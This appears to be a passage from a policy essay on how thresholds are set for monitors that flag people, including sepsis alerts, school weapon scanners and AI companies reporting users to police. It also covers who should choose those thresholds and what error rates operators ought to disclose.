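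Suppose that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and that the company bears a tenth of the harm from misses, through lawsuits and bad publicity, but only a hundredth of the harm from false alarms. It will act as if a miss were as bad as 10,000 false alarms. For the example monitor, that lowers the threshold from 2.27 to 1.50 and raises the share of harmless exchanges flagged from 1.2% to 6.7%. The bias can also run the other way, because if annoyed subscribers leave but nobody traces harm back to the company, it will prefer a setting that misses more.

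A hospital or school knows its own staff, buildings and risks. The thresholds in the sepsis study ranged from 14 to 37, which is good evidence that somebody local has to be involved. But many institutions can't measure the effects of their setting. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Measurement is even harder for a school, which needs about 60 weapons to tell a catch rate of 95% from one of 78%. If students bring in two a year, that takes 30 years. Officials can instead carry test knives through the scanner to learn quickly whether a higher sensitivity is worth the searches.

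Legislators and regulators can take account of people who have no contract with anyone involved, such as the victims in Tumbler Ridge or a user whom OpenAI wrongly reports. Van Dort argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. Without one, a private company decides which conversations to report to the police, and governments influence the company informally. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that Canadian politicians summoned OpenAI's leaders after the shooting. According to a headline in The Logic, the federal government threatened legislation unless the company made changes. The US government similarly influenced Fable 5's cybersecurity filter.

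Governments also tend to act after a visible disaster, when they hear mostly about misses. If a law fined companies for failing to report a dangerous user but not for reporting a harmless one, their safest choice would be to report almost everyone they had doubts about. The police would then face alert fatigue too, with more reports than they could investigate well. A better law would also give companies a reason to avoid false reports, for example by requiring an independent audit of a sample of their reports. Legislators should probably not fix a numerical threshold, because the same number can have different effects after a model is updated or moved to another hospital.

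These strengths and weaknesses suggest dividing the decision. When errors harm strangers, a public body is best placed to decide how bad each error is or which limits apply, and it can hold hearings where both groups of victims speak. The institution using the monitor can then use the provider's measurements to set a local threshold that reflects those decisions. Adults can keep control over settings that affect only themselves. This arrangement is slow, and a bad judgement by the public body would affect everyone. A company facing a new threat will sometimes have to choose a setting first and justify it later.

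### What outsiders would need to know

Whoever chooses, other people can judge the choice only if they know what it does. Publishing the raw threshold isn't enough, because a sepsis score of 30 means different things in Michigan and Oregon. A useful disclosure would contain:

- the threshold, what happens to a flagged case, and the catch rate and false positive rate at that threshold
- the same rates for each major group of people, with the number of cases behind them
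- the reason for the threshold, including the cost ratio or limit that the operator used and who approved it
- the date of each change and what prompted it

Wong and colleagues checked the sepsis model for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those that followed the groups' sepsis rates. But they compared the groups' AUCs and typical scores, which could miss differences in errors, because two groups with the same AUC can have very different rates of missed cases and false alarms at the same threshold.

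OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026 and about 126,600 reports to a US centre for missing and exploited children. The figures don't show how often a report was mistaken. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. Rijo points out that it hasn't committed to publishing how many reports it makes to police in each country or the error rates of its age prediction.

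For police reports, OpenAI could state how many accounts its staff investigated, how many they reported, and in how many cases the police found supporting evidence, such as a weapon or a victim who confirmed the threats. Misses are harder to count, but independent reviewers could look for them by rereading the accounts that OpenAI closed for violent content and didn't report. This group, which included the Tumbler Ridge account, is far smaller than all of ChatGPT's traffic, and its users are much more likely to be dangerous.

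Regulators may have to compel some of this. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and in October the company asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In a consultant's blog post, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) says that Anthropic reported two users to the police within six weeks and had published no threshold for doing so.

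Companies can reply that disclosure helps people evade the monitor. That is a good reason to keep some details confidential, such as the phrases that trigger a review or the kinds of knife that a scanner misses. It is a weaker reason to withhold error rates, because a teenager can't work out how to pass an age check from the fact that 12% of minors pass as adults.

Small numbers cause a problem that is harder to fix. A few hundred reports a year, divided among many countries, leave only a handful in most of them, so detailed figures could identify the people involved. The figures would also be very imprecise. If a company reported ten people in one country and two turned out to be harmless, the true share of mistaken reports could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Outsiders would need several years of figures, or a careful reading of individual cases, to tell whether users in one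 country face more false reports than users in another.
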